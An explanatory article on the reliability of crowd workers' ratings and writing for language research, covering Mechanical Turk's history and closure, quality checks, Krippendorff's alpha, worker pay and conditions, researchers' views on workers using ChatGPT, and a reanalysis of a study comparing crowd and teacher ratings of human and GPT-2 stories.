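# Crowd workers' reliability in open-ended text tasks, and their use of ChatGPT to answer

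## How crowd workers write and judge text for researchers

Crowdsourcing is the practice of splitting a job into small paid tasks and offering them online to a large pool of people, called crowd workers. Workers earn a fee for each task through a platform and usually never meet the requesters, the clients who post the tasks and pay for them. Language researchers have been requesters for about two decades. They pay crowd workers to write text (summaries, stories, answers to questions) and to judge text written by people or programs. Researchers use much of this text and these judgments to build and test language models, the systems such as ChatGPT that produce text in reply to a prompt.

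Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in language processing, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowds. Of those 100, 58 collected it to evaluate model output, 38 to train models, 35 for behavioural or cognitive studies, and 33 for opinion surveys (many gave more than one purpose). All these uses depend on a person reading the task and answering it with some care. That has been harder to assume since ChatGPT was released in November 2022, because a worker can now paste the task into a chatbot and submit a model-written answer. Researchers already had methods for catching careless answers long before chatbots.

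### Mechanical Turk and its successors

Most of the early evidence comes from a single marketplace, Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005 and closed on 30 September 2026. It was named after a chess-playing automaton that Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Hungarian nobleman, built in 1769. The machine beat nearly all its opponents because a chess master was hidden inside. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the service "artificial artificial intelligence" because a program could send out a question and get back an answer that seemed to come from software but was typed by a person.

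Amazon first built Mechanical Turk to help label data for its own store, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Press reports usually say it has more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, but that figure comes from Amazon's documentation and isn't a recent count of active workers. Kauffman's *Mechanical Turk is Closing* (2026) lists surveys, data collection, AI training, content moderation and government work among the tasks. Kauffman began the work in 2015, when an illness made it necessary to earn a living from home, and like many others relied on it as a full-time job.

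Amazon stopped taking new customers for Mechanical Turk on 30 July 2026. On 25 August Annie Palmer of CNBC reported that the whole service would close, and Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) confirm that it did, on the announced date. Amazon's notice gave no explanation beyond "an assessment". TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* links the closure to AI, and several reports cite a 2023 estimate of how many workers were already using language models, but the journalists drew that link themselves. Krista Pawloski, an organiser with the workers' group Turkopticon, told CNBC that the platform had declined more slowly, as Amazon put less into it and competitors drew its workers away.

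Some of those competitors now do the work that Mechanical Turk did. Researchers can post studies on Prolific to a pool of registered participants. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 53 of the 100 researchers had used Prolific and 47 had used Mechanical Turk. AI companies also buy data produced by people from contractor firms such as Scale AI, Mercor and Surge AI. The Next Web describes the newer firms as selling curated workforces and expert annotation, whereas Mechanical Turk offered tasks at a few cents each to almost anyone who signed up.

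### How a task runs

A task on Mechanical Turk, officially a Human Intelligence Task or HIT, was a web form with instructions and one or more questions. The requester wrote it, set the fee and time limit, and chose how many different workers should answer each item. Workers accepted a task from a list of those open to them, then filled it in and submitted it before a timer ran out. Under the rules in Amazon's *FAQs* for workers, the requester then had 30 days to approve the work and release the fee, or to reject it and pay nothing. If the requester did nothing, Amazon approved the work automatically. Requesters could also pay a bonus for good work. Amazon took no part in requesters' decisions and advised workers who thought a rejection unfair to write to the requester.

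Workers are paid per item, which rewards speed. The threat of rejection discourages rushing, because a worker whose answer is rejected loses the fee and gets a lower approval rate, the share of past tasks that requesters have approved. Workers with a low rate are shut out of later tasks. But requesters can only reject work they recognise as bad. A wrong label may take a second to spot, while someone has to read a dull or borrowed paragraph and make a judgement.

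Requesters also use the record to choose workers in advance. Amazon's guide for requesters, *Selecting eligible workers*, gives the example of requiring an approval rate of at least 95 percent. Workshop notes for researchers on communitydata.science combine the same rate with a minimum of 1,000 approved tasks. Requesters could also limit a task to workers in certain countries, although Amazon based a worker's location on the mailing address on the account. For an extra fee, they could use Masters, workers Amazon had selected with statistical models for consistently good results across many requesters.

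These filters are crude. Amazon treated workers with fewer than 100 submissions as having a 100 percent approval rate, so newcomers passed a 95 percent threshold. This is one reason to require a minimum number of completed tasks as well. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) found that requesters could get high-quality labels with a lower minimum, though the pattern varied by task. An approval rate earned by tagging photographs also seems a weak guide to how well a worker will summarise an article.

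Requesters build other checks into the task itself. An attention check is an item that anyone who reads the instructions will get right, such as a line telling the worker to pick the third option. A gold question is an ordinary item whose answer the requester already knows. Requesters also give the same item to several workers and compare the results.

### Writing and rating, closed and open-ended

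Gold questions and comparisons between workers both work best when a task has a right answer. Workers produce text in writing tasks and judge text produced by someone or something else in rating tasks. Either kind of task can be closed, with one correct answer, or open-ended, with many acceptable ones.

Transcribing a recording is a closed writing task, while writing a story is an open-ended one. Deciding whether one sentence follows logically from another is a closed rating task. Scoring a story from 1 to 5 for how enjoyable it is is open-ended, even though the worker only clicks a number, because two careful readers can give it a 2 and a 4 without either making a mistake.

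### Why a majority vote works for labels

Much of researchers' confidence in crowd workers goes back to a paper on closed tasks and simple numeric scores. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) had Mechanical Turk workers repeat five labelling tasks for which expert answers already existed, with ten workers labelling each item. (Strictly, these were ten accounts, since one person could break the rules and run several.) The 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total.

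In the most detailed test, workers scored 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Snow and colleagues then computed the correlation with the experts' scores, where 1 is a perfect match. Averaged over the six emotions, the correlation was 0.417 for a single worker and 0.576 for a single expert compared with the other experts. The mean of four workers' scores reached 0.589 and the mean of ten reached 0.669. On average, it took four non-experts to match one expert, but the number varied by emotion. Two workers were enough for anger, surprise took nine, and for fear even ten fell just short of one expert.

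When workers chose from a fixed set of answers, Snow and colleagues used the majority's choice. In a task judging whether one sentence follows from another, the majority of ten workers was right 89.7 percent of the time, slightly below the 91 to 96 percent agreement between experts in earlier studies. In another task, workers chose which of three senses "president" had in each of 177 passages. The majority differed from the expert label once, by nine votes to one, and on inspection the expert label was wrong.

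Simple arithmetic explains such results. If each worker picks the right one of two labels 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 78 percent of the time, a majority of five 84 percent and a majority of nine 90 percent. Pooling helps because the mistakes do not all fall on the same items. But if a shared misunderstanding leaves each worker right only 40 percent of the time, by the same calculation a majority of nine is right just 27 percent of the time. Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023), in *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations*, advise pooling answers only where workers have little systematic bias, since pooling can amplify a shared bias.

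Snow and colleagues weighted each worker's vote by accuracy, which they estimated from items with known answers. In the simplest version, a worker with accuracy $a$ gets a weight of $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. Someone who guesses at random (50 percent) gets a weight of zero, and one worker at 90 percent, with a weight of 2.2, outweighs five workers at 60 percent, with 0.41 each. A fuller version, which also accounted for the direction in which each worker tended to err, raised accuracy by an average of 4 points on the sentence task and by 3.4 points on a task about the order of events. The method requires some items whose answers the requester already knows.

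### Why it fails for free text

Snow and colleagues deliberately used only tasks with a multiple-choice answer or a number within a fixed range. Majority voting, as Braylan and colleagues explain, needs a set of possible answers small enough that some workers will give the same one. If ten workers summarise the same article, the requester gets ten different summaries, each with one vote.

Researchers can work around this when all the texts are meant to say the same thing. For translations, Braylan and colleagues measure how far apart two answers are instead of checking whether they are identical. Two translations that differ by a word can then support each other, and the method can use the distances to estimate which workers are more dependable. *Human-LLM Hybrid Text Answer Aggregation for Crowd Annotations*, a 2024 paper on text answers of this kind, distinguishes methods that select one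 of the workers' answers from methods in which a person or a language model reads them all and writes a new one.

Neither approach helps much with stories or opinions. The answer closest to all the others is the most typical one, but a requester who wanted ten different stories needs all ten. Braylan and colleagues caution against pooling answers when many are equally valid and their variety is worth keeping. Without pooling, a lazy or model-written answer goes into the data as it is, with no other answers to offset it.

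### Reliability and validity

Even where pooling works, it improves only the reliability of a result (whether a requester would get it again, say from a fresh group of workers), not its validity (whether it measures what the requester wants to measure).

Data can be reliable without being valid. Suppose a requester wants to know which of two systems writes more accurate summaries, but shows workers the summaries without the original articles. The workers cannot check any facts, so they judge how smoothly the summaries read, and they largely agree. The data are reliable because a second group of workers would produce the same ranking, but they measure fluency instead of accuracy. Hiring more workers would make the ranking more stable without correcting it.

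Chatbots can have the same effect in a writing task. If fifty workers use the same chatbot to answer an opinion question, their answers will probably be similar, and repeating the study would produce much the same answers. The requester has then measured how the chatbot tends to answer and learned almost nothing about the workers' own opinions.

Noisy scores do less harm when they center on roughly the right values. Single workers' scores in the headline study were noisy in this way, which is why averaging the scores of ten workers gave a result so close to the experts'.

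Reliability is also easier to check than validity, because it requires only a second set of ratings. Validity has to be checked against an outside standard, which may not exist for open-ended work. This is presumably why papers often report inter-annotator agreement, the extent to which different people give the same item the same rating or label, and discuss validity less.

### Krippendorff's alpha

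The plain percentage of agreement flatters raters, because some agreement comes free. Two people who answer a yes-or-no question by flipping coins will agree half the time. Krippendorff's alpha is a common correction for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement that the raters actually show and $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect by chance. If the raters never disagree, $D_o$ is 0 and alpha is 1. If they disagree as often as chance would have them do, alpha is 0, and if they disagree more often than that, it is negative.

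Krippendorff's smallest example has two raters, Meg and Owen, who sort ten items into 0 or 1. They agree on six and disagree on four, so $D_o$ is 0.4. To find $D_e$, put all twenty ratings into one bag, which then holds fourteen 0s and six 1s, and draw two without looking. The chance that they differ is

$$D_e = \frac{2 \times 14 \times 6}{20 \times 19} = 0.442$$

and alpha is $1 - 0.4/0.442$, or 0.095. Six out of ten may sound like fair agreement, but nearly all of it is what chance would give.

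The contents of the bag matter as much as the number of disagreements. The table compares Meg and Owen with two invented pairs of raters, where each pair agrees on nine items out of ten.

| Two raters, ten items | Ratings in the bag | $D_o$ | $D_e$ | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meg and Owen agree on 6 | 14 and 6 | 0.40 | 0.442 | 0.095 |
| Agree on 9, both ratings in common use | 11 and 9 | 0.10 | 0.521 | 0.81 |
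| Agree on 9, all ratings but one identical | 19 and 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The zero in the last row doesn't depend on the number of items. With $N$ items and a single dissenting rating, $D_o$ and $D_e$ both equal $1/N$, so alpha is exactly 0 whether the raters agree on 9 items out of 10 or on 999 out of 1,000.

The same effect appears in real data, including with Cohen's kappa, an older measure that corrects for chance in a similar way. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters agreed on 13 of 14 items for one attribute, yet kappa was 0.00. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings that matched exactly 78.6 percent of the time and never differed by more than one point. Splitting the data can cause the problem. *RedactionBench* (2026), which deals with blacking out sensitive text, reports alpha separately for passages that nearly everyone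 would black out and those that nearly everyone would leave alone. Alpha breaks down for both, even where raw agreement is high.

Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault, as *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) recounts. Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance agreement as if raters assigned every rating at random. Kraemer and colleagues answer that high reliability is very hard to achieve with any measure when the items are nearly all alike. For alpha, Kraemer's view seems better. Krippendorff describes zero as the value that appears when raters cannot tell the items apart, and nineteen identical ratings out of twenty are no evidence that they can. The raters were not necessarily careless, though. If all ten summaries really were fluent, they were right to call nearly all of them fluent. A low alpha alone doesn't show whether the raters were careless or the summaries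 were alike, which is a good reason to report the raw agreement beside it, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does.

Alpha also comes in several versions, and the choice matters for ratings on a scale. The interval version weights each disagreement by the square of the gap, so ratings of 4 and 5 for the same story count as a disagreement of 1, while ratings of 1 and 5 count as 16. In an example from Krippendorff with four raters and twelve items, the same ratings give an alpha of 0.743 if the numbers are treated as names for categories, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as points on an even scale. Two studies that report different alphas may therefore differ only in the version they used.

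## Four views on whether crowd text can be trusted

People who know crowd work well disagree about why its open-ended answers are often poor. Some researchers conclude that experts should do open-ended work, while worker advocates blame low pay and bad instructions. Since ChatGPT's release, people have also disagreed about whether a worker who uses a chatbot has spoiled the data or has only used an ordinary writing tool.

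### Open-ended work needs experts

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, make the case for experts. They had Mechanical Turk workers and English teachers rate the same short stories. The workers, unlike the teachers, gave human-written and model-written stories similar scores unless they saw them side by side. The argument runs roughly as follows:

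1. Software cannot score a story well by comparing it with a human-written reference text, because a good story need not resemble any other. Everything therefore rests on human judges.
2. Judging takes careful reading and a settled sense of what deserves a 2 or a 4. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle into the scale.
3. Anonymous piecework supplies neither. Most workers rate only a story or two, and the few who rate many earn more by hurrying.
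4. Requesters cannot screen out the hurried readers by approval rate, because they seldom reject anyone's work. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95 percent of workers had a rate of 98 percent or higher.

"The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation" concludes that researchers should use expert raters "whenever possible", and that the extra cost is small. Three ratings for each of 200 stories cost $144 on Mechanical Turk, $187.50 with teachers its authors knew, and $262.50 with certified teachers from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. For researchers who must use a crowd, the paper recommends a language test, practice items and a limit on how many items one worker may rate.

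A narrower version of this view, that crowd workers judge certain qualities of a text poorly, is easier to defend. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites work in which crowd workers could judge some qualities of a text but had great difficulty judging whether it was useful or repetitive. It also cites a finding that Mechanical Turk workers tend to judge form more than content. If so, a fluent text full of errors would score well, and adding more raters would not correct the score.

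The experts' contribution is less clear. The Upwork teachers were strangers hired online, and their ratings led to the same conclusions, so hiring people online is not the problem. But unlike the crowd workers, all the teachers had training, each rated all 400 stories, and they received a flat fee for the whole job. Someone without a teaching certificate might also read carefully if hired to rate every story for a flat fee.

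### Better conditions bring better work

Worker advocates think crowd text can be trusted. They assume that workers respond to what a task rewards. If a requester pays a few cents per item, explains little and can refuse payment without giving a reason, a sensible worker hurries and takes no risks. Advocates therefore see a poor answer as evidence about the task as much as about the worker, and say requesters who want better answers should pay properly, write clearer instructions and allow enough time.

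Krystal Kauffman and Adrienne Williams describe an extreme case in the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2023). In August 2022 a requester called AI Insights posted more than 70,000 tasks on Mechanical Turk, then rejected the completed work in bulk without explanation. The workers, some of whom had done hundreds of tasks, were not paid and their approval rates fell, but AI Insights could keep their work. Amazon declined to intervene, and the requester returned under a new name. Kauffman also describes suspensions caused by faulty algorithms, and security rules that could ban workers for sharing an internet address with a relative in the same house.

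More than half of the crowd workers in a 2016 Pew study made less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Krista Pawloski, who began working on Mechanical Turk in 2008, cites the study in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* (2026).

Workers at the contractor firms that now supply AI companies make similar complaints. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Most worked for contractors such as Telus, GlobalLogic and Scale AI. Respondents' median pay was $15 an hour, but two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 percent said their employer paid them for that time.

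Several of the findings bear directly on quality. More than half of the workers with a target time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One had five minutes to check videos that could run for three hours. Only 13 percent said they had been trained for every task they received, and only 14 percent found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. One worker, a fact checker in Florida, guessed that three-quarters of all poor or unusable work came from poor instructions.

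Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, asked Mechanical Turk workers what affects their work. When a question about sentiment or a subjective rating confused them, 69 percent wanted to know its purpose, and half wanted more context. Many of the usual safeguards did not work as intended. Some requesters set a minimum time to stop people rushing, but 41.5 percent of workers said they used the extra time for something else. One worker on Reddit described finishing a survey, making lunch, and then submitting it. About 80 percent of workers said they would answer untruthfully if a question seemed to invade their privacy, and 52 percent said questions about age led them to do so.

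On average, the workers wanted at least $13.72 an hour, and many said that higher pay or a bonus made them try harder. But one said that extremely high pay causes rushing, because everyone tries to complete as many tasks as possible before the batch runs out. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend paying about $15 an hour and not much more, stating the purpose of subjective tasks, and giving a reason for every rejection.

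*The Problems with Proxies* (2024) criticizes requesters instead, arguing that they take credit for good data and mention the people behind it only to blame them as "bad actors". The criticism has some merit, because a requester can see who submitted a bad answer but has no similar record of who was misled by badly written instructions.

There is strong evidence that conditions are often bad, but the evidence that better conditions are enough to fix open-ended work is much weaker, because nearly all of it consists of workers' own accounts. People with a grievance may also have been more likely to answer a survey that a union circulated through social media and worker networks. In two studies, fair pay alone did not secure careful work. Huang and colleagues based their fee on $15 an hour and asked workers about their own interests, yet had to discard 59 of 207 responses as spam or incomplete.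 Karpinska and colleagues set their fees to come to at least $14 an hour, and many of their workers still rushed. Both teams paid per task, though, so a fair fee that does not reward speed might do better.

### Human data must stay human

Chatbots add a different problem, because a model-written answer can be fluent and accurate but still useless to the requester. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) warned about this problem in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, after estimating that workers had a model's help with a third or more of the summaries in a small Mechanical Turk study.

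They argue that it makes no sense to pay a worker who secretly passes the task to a chatbot, whatever the requester needs. If the requester needs something that only people can supply, such as a human standard for testing models or a record of how people behave, a model-written answer doesn't supply it. If a model's answer would do, the requester could have prompted a model directly, probably for less money, and would have known what they were getting. A requester who cannot tell who wrote what also has reason to doubt the honest answers. Veselovsky and his co-authors conclude that platforms, researchers and workers must find ways to "ensure that human data remain human".

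The task they used came from a 2019 experiment on how information gets lost when people summarise medical abstracts and others then summarise those summaries, as in the children's game of telephone. The experiment measured those losses, so an excellent summary from a chatbot would have ruined it by leaving less out.

The claim that the requester might as well have prompted the model is the weaker half of the argument, because it is true only of workers who just copy and paste. A worker who reads the source, checks the model's draft against it and corrects a mistake does work the requester would otherwise have to pay someone else to do. The three researchers allow for this, and suggest that crowd workers may come to serve as a human filter, finding where models succeed and where they fail. But the requester has to know that workers are doing this, because it is hard to use an answer as either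 a person's own words or a checked draft without knowing which it is.

### Model help is often acceptable

The same three researchers soon warned against conflating model use with cheating. They did so in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2023), written with three co-authors, two of them at Prolific. They argue that people increasingly write with models in daily life, and that in some studies a model's help could improve the work. They also ask whether text is "synthetic" if its author used a spellchecker. If the help preserves what the requester wanted to collect, it is hard to say what the worker has done wrong, at least where nobody prohibited using a model.

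The 2025 journal version of *Prevalence and Prevention* suggests that requesters consider whether their study aims to learn about human behaviour, preferences or opinions and, if so, whether the diversity of the answers matters. The authors expect model use to do most harm when both are true, as in a survey of attitudes to climate change. Earlier studies found that models' answers to multiple-choice questions are closer to the views of liberal, wealthy people and favour protecting the environment, so workers who let a chatbot answer could distort the survey's results. Using a model to look up the year a treaty was signed would not cause this problem, as long as the year is correct.

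Prolific takes the same view in its article on the research, calling it a mistake to treat model use as cheating in every study. Prolific has a commercial interest in reassuring researchers, but many researchers with no such interest agree.

A bolder version of this view is that the model should do the job openly. In 2023 Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli reported that ChatGPT labelled some kinds of text more accurately than Mechanical Turk workers. Turkopticon's *Beware the Hype* (2023), a reply by workers who do such labelling, dismissed the study as a quick experiment with a fashionable tool. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) explores a compromise in which a "digital twin", a model that stands in for a particular worker, answers with that worker's feedback. The research team showed the system to five crowd workers and four researchers and interviewed them. Participants' trust in it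 depended on the task, and they raised concerns about privacy and data ownership. Nine interviews are too few to establish how common these concerns are.

### What researchers have seen and would allow

Velutharambath and colleagues provide the best evidence of what researchers think. Their survey ran from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 401 people who opened it, 162 finished, and the team kept 155 responses. Nine of those respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey, which the team had not prohibited.

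Of the 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowds, 44 had noticed workers using language models. Among those with more than five years of crowdsourcing experience, 60 percent had, perhaps because they had run more studies. Each researcher counts once, whether one worker used a chatbot or hundreds did, so the 44 percent doesn't measure the share of workers or answers involved. The other 56 researchers may have received no such answers or may have missed them.

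The table gives the main responses from the 44, who could choose more than one answer to each question.

| Question | Response | Researchers (of 44) |
|---|---|---|
| What suggested model use? | Writing style typical of AI | 28 |
| | Unusually fast completion | 28 |
| | Overly fluent or generic answers | 19 |
| | Close similarity between workers' answers | 14 |
| | Formatting marks left in the text | 14 |
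| | Resemblance to known model output | 13 |
| | The worker disclosed it | 9 |
| | Detection software | 5 |
| What happened to the data? | Excluded | 25 |
| | Kept, with a label | 12 |
| | Set aside for separate analysis | 11 |
| | Kept without special treatment | 6 |
| What happened to the worker? | Submission rejected | 17 |
| | Worker blocked | 17 |
| | No action | 13 |

Most signs of model use are matters of judgement. Fast completion is more reliable than the rest because, as Velutharambath and colleagues point out, it is a good sign of low effort whether or not the worker used a model. Style is much less reliable. Only nine researchers had a worker admit to using a model, yet 17 rejected submissions and seven withheld payment. If they mistook a worker's own polished prose for a model's, that worker lost a fee and got a mark on their record. Worker advocates complain about unexplained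 rejections like these, and suspicion of chatbots gives requesters a new reason for them.

Of the 44, 41 had expected some workers to use models. Thirty-one had taken precautions: 21 warned workers about model use, 19 included attention checks, 10 disabled copying and pasting, and six added a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. The other ten who had expected model use did nothing, five of them because they were unsure what to do.

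The survey also asked everyone, including those who had never used a crowd, how model-written text affects research that relies on human writing. Among 127 usable answers, the most common worry, raised by 29 people, was that results would no longer be valid. Another 24 said that answers would become more alike, and 12 mentioned the risk of training future systems on such text. Two said that crowd data was already so poor that little would be lost.

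Of the 120 people who gave a substantive answer on whether model use is ever acceptable, 14 (11.7 percent) said never, and one argued that if a model is to do the task, the researcher can use the model directly. Sixty-one (50.8 percent) named cases where partial use might be fine. The most common was polishing language, with 22 mentions, followed by factual tasks and having people check a model's drafts, with 10 each. Six mentioned help for people who find writing difficult, such as non-native speakers or people with dyslexia. Forty (33.3 percent) named studies in which unrestricted use is appropriate.

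That last figure makes researchers seem more tolerant of model use than they are. The question was whether model use could be acceptable in any task or situation, and 32 of the 40 had in mind studies of how people use language models. Someone who would ban chatbots from every opinion survey could give the same answer. The percentages therefore count the cases people thought of and don't sort researchers into opposing groups. Even so, only about one in nine rejected model use outright.

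Velutharambath and colleagues recruited volunteer respondents through social media, mailing lists and emails to researchers who had recently published language-processing papers. They acknowledge that people who already saw model use as a problem were more likely to take part. Psychologists and other social scientists, who often need a person's own opinion more than a good text, were a minority of respondents. The survey recorded what researchers noticed but did not test whether their suspicions were correct.

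### Where the views conflict

These views are largely compatible. Karpinska and colleagues themselves write that underpaying crowd workers harms the quality of research. Huang and colleagues recommend paid qualification tasks, which would serve some of the same purpose as the practice items that Karpinska and colleagues propose. Requesters can also insist on human answers in some studies and allow chatbots in others, as long as they decide in advance what each study needs and tell the workers. One researcher could consistently hire teachers to judge stories, pay a crowd fairly for its unaided opinions, and let workers use a model for factual questions.

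Whether workers should be allowed to polish their answers with a model is harder to settle. One survey respondent would accept a model's help with the language of answers "that contain their private opinions". Workers may see the model as just a better spellchecker. But Velutharambath and colleagues cite evidence that even light editing by a model can change a text's meaning and voice, which matters in an opinion study because the requester is paying for the worker's own meaning.

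Other disagreements depend on facts. The case for experts depends on how strong the evidence is that crowd ratings of open-ended text are unreliable, and advocates of better conditions need to show that the same kind of worker does well on well-designed tasks. The quality of what workers wrote before chatbots also matters. If much of it was already careless or copied, model-written answers have replaced something less valuable than the phrase "human data" suggests.

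Keeping chatbots out becomes more urgent as more workers use them to write answers. The value of a ban depends on whether requesters can reliably prevent or detect this use. If they can't, a ban may mostly burden honest workers. Those who would tolerate the practice have to show that model-written answers do little damage in the data used to evaluate or train models, and an answer that is harmless for one purpose may not be for the other.

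The remaining question is whether experts, models or some mix of both with the crowd should do the work. Hiring experts does not by itself resolve the workers' complaints. A contractor's employee with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the firm had recruited specialists in biology, then given them the same tasks as everyone else.

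## Are crowd ratings of open-ended text reliable?

The case for hiring experts relies heavily on the story experiment by Karpinska and colleagues. It shows that crowd ratings of stories can change from one day to the next and can miss large differences in quality. It is weaker evidence that teachers judge better because they are teachers, since they also had an easier comparison to make. Later studies found that workers can agree with one another but not with experts, which is a harder problem.

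### What researchers left unreported

Karpinska and colleagues first read 45 papers, published from 2018 to 2020 at three language-processing conferences, that used Mechanical Turk to evaluate stories, puns, metaphors and other open-ended text. Of these, 32 don't report the qualifications workers needed, 35 don't report their pay, and 14 don't report the number of raters. All the text was in English, but only 11 papers mention a language test or restricting workers to English-speaking countries. Without such details, nobody can properly repeat an evaluation or tell whether a surprising score came from the text or the raters.

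In 24 of the papers, workers rated text on a 5-point scale, usually labeled only at the two ends. The most common number of raters per item was three. Karpinska and colleagues copied this design so that their results would apply to ordinary practice. They also had workers rate human-written stories on the same scales, since these should score higher if the ratings measure quality.

### Stories by people and by GPT-2

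The stories were responses to 200 prompts from a Reddit forum where people write fiction on request. For each prompt, the team had one story by a Reddit user and one by GPT-2, a 2019 language model they had trained further on stories from the forum. They cut every story to at most 150 words.

Three workers scored each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence (how well the sentences fit together), relevance to the prompt, and likability. Each worker could take part in only one experiment, and saw only human stories, only GPT-2's, or one of each side by side. The team ran the human-only version on three days. Three English teachers then rated all the stories, one at a time.

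The table gives mean scores from workers who passed all the team's filters and from the teachers. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, is in brackets.

| Raters | Stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, day 1 | Human only | 4.00 (0.21) | 4.11 (0.14) | 3.71 (0.27) | 3.37 (0.11) |
| Crowd, day 2 | Human only | 3.86 (−0.03) | 3.92 (−0.03) | 3.71 (0.02) | 3.73 (−0.04) |
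| Crowd, day 3 | Human only | 3.98 (0.18) | 4.05 (0.13) | 3.46 (0.26) | 3.42 (0.07) |
| Crowd | GPT-2 only | 3.94 (0.11) | 3.82 (0.05) | 3.44 (0.10) | 3.42 (0.02) |
| Crowd, side by side | Human | 3.83 (0.13) | 3.83 (0.07) | 3.49 (0.20) | 3.48 (0.03) |
| Crowd, side by side | GPT-2 | 3.82 (0.10) | 3.39 (0.04) | 2.70 (0.06) | 2.99 (−0.04) |
| Teachers | Human | 4.50 (0.19) | 4.38 (0.14) | 3.82 (0.25) | 3.69 (−0.01) |
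| Teachers | GPT-2 | 4.56 (0.00) | 3.73 (0.17) | 2.54 (0.54) | 2.96 (−0.07) |

Workers who saw only GPT-2's stories rated their coherence 3.82, slightly below the 3.92 to 4.11 that other workers gave the human stories. The gap widened when workers saw both kinds together, with GPT-2's stories scoring 3.39 and the human stories 3.83. Teachers never saw the stories side by side but still rated GPT-2's clearly lower, at 3.73 compared with 4.38. The gap was widest on relevance, because GPT-2's stories often strayed from the prompt within a few sentences. Neither teachers nor workers rated the human stories clearly higher on grammar, which is reasonable because GPT-2's sentences were mostly grammatical.

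The paper concludes that workers "fail to distinguish" human stories from GPT-2 stories unless they see both together. Its appendix supports a weaker claim. Human stories scored significantly higher on at least one scale on each of the three days: coherence and relevance on day 1, relevance and likability on day 2, and only coherence on day 3. So workers did notice a difference, but a researcher who ran the study once would have found GPT-2 weaker on different scales depending on the day.

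### Different days, different crowds

Mean ratings of the same human stories varied from day to day, even though each mean in the table came from 600 ratings, which should make it stable. Mean relevance was 3.71 on two days and 3.46 on the third, and mean likability ranged from 3.37 to 3.73. Agreement on relevance was 0.27 on day 1, near zero on day 2, and 0.26 on day 3.

A likely reason is that the 600 ratings came from few people. Most workers rated one or two stories, while a handful rated more than half of them. The mean therefore depends on the rating habits of those few workers, who differ from one day to the next. This also weakens the paper's significance tests, which treat every rating as independent, because ten hasty ratings from one person provide much less evidence than ten from different people.

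Filtering workers by record and country helped somewhat. With no filter, alpha for the coherence of human stories was 0.02. It rose to 0.14 when Karpinska and colleagues required an approval rate above 90 percent, at least 1,000 approved tasks and a location in an English-speaking country. The country filter accounted for half of that improvement. Workers from other countries with equally good records gave the human stories only 3.45 for coherence, lower than the score that workers in English-speaking countries gave GPT-2's stories.

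The filters did not stop workers from rushing, and Mechanical Turk's records overstated how long they spent on each task. The platform timed each task from acceptance to submission, but many workers accepted several tasks at once in separate browser tabs, so the time recorded for one task included time spent on others. Karpinska and colleagues instead measured the time between one submission and the next. One worker whom the platform logged at an average of 360 seconds per story averaged 22 seconds by this measure, with a median of 13. The fastest teacher took about four times as long.

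The team then discarded the ratings of every worker whose median time was under 40 seconds, a lenient cutoff for reading a paragraph and scoring it four ways. This removed 42 percent of all ratings on average, and between 20 and 72 percent in individual experiments. On day 2, discarding them raised the coherence score of the human stories from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' score. Choosing workers with even better records barely helped. Among workers with a 99 percent approval rate and 10,000 approved tasks, 35 percent of the ratings still came from people below the cutoff.

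### How much the teachers' result proves

The teachers had an advantage besides their training. All three rated the 200 human stories a week before the 200 GPT-2 stories, so they could compare the two. They reported having to adjust their scale because GPT-2's stories were so much worse. Crowd workers who saw only GPT-2's stories lacked this comparison and may have started giving a 4 to the least muddled ones. Karpinska and colleagues suggest this explanation, and the side-by-side results support it.

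A rough calculation suggests that haste and the lack of a side-by-side comparison explain most of the difference between workers and teachers. If 42 percent of the crowd's ratings came from people who barely read and so favoured neither kind of story, and everyone else judged as the teachers did, the crowd's gaps between human and GPT-2 stories would be 58 percent of the teachers'. That is 0.38 rather than 0.65 on coherence, 0.74 rather than 1.28 on relevance, and 0.42 rather than 0.73 on likability. When workers rated the stories side by side, their actual gaps were slightly larger, at 0.44, 0.79 and 0.49. The match may be partly luck, since 42 percent is an average over several experiments. When workers rated the stories separately, the gaps were at most 0.31 and sometimes zero, too small for haste alone to explain.

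A cleaner test would have had the same crowd workers rate 200 human stories and then 200 GPT-2 stories, or had some teachers see only GPT-2 stories. Without such a test, it is unclear how much of the teachers' success came from their being teachers.

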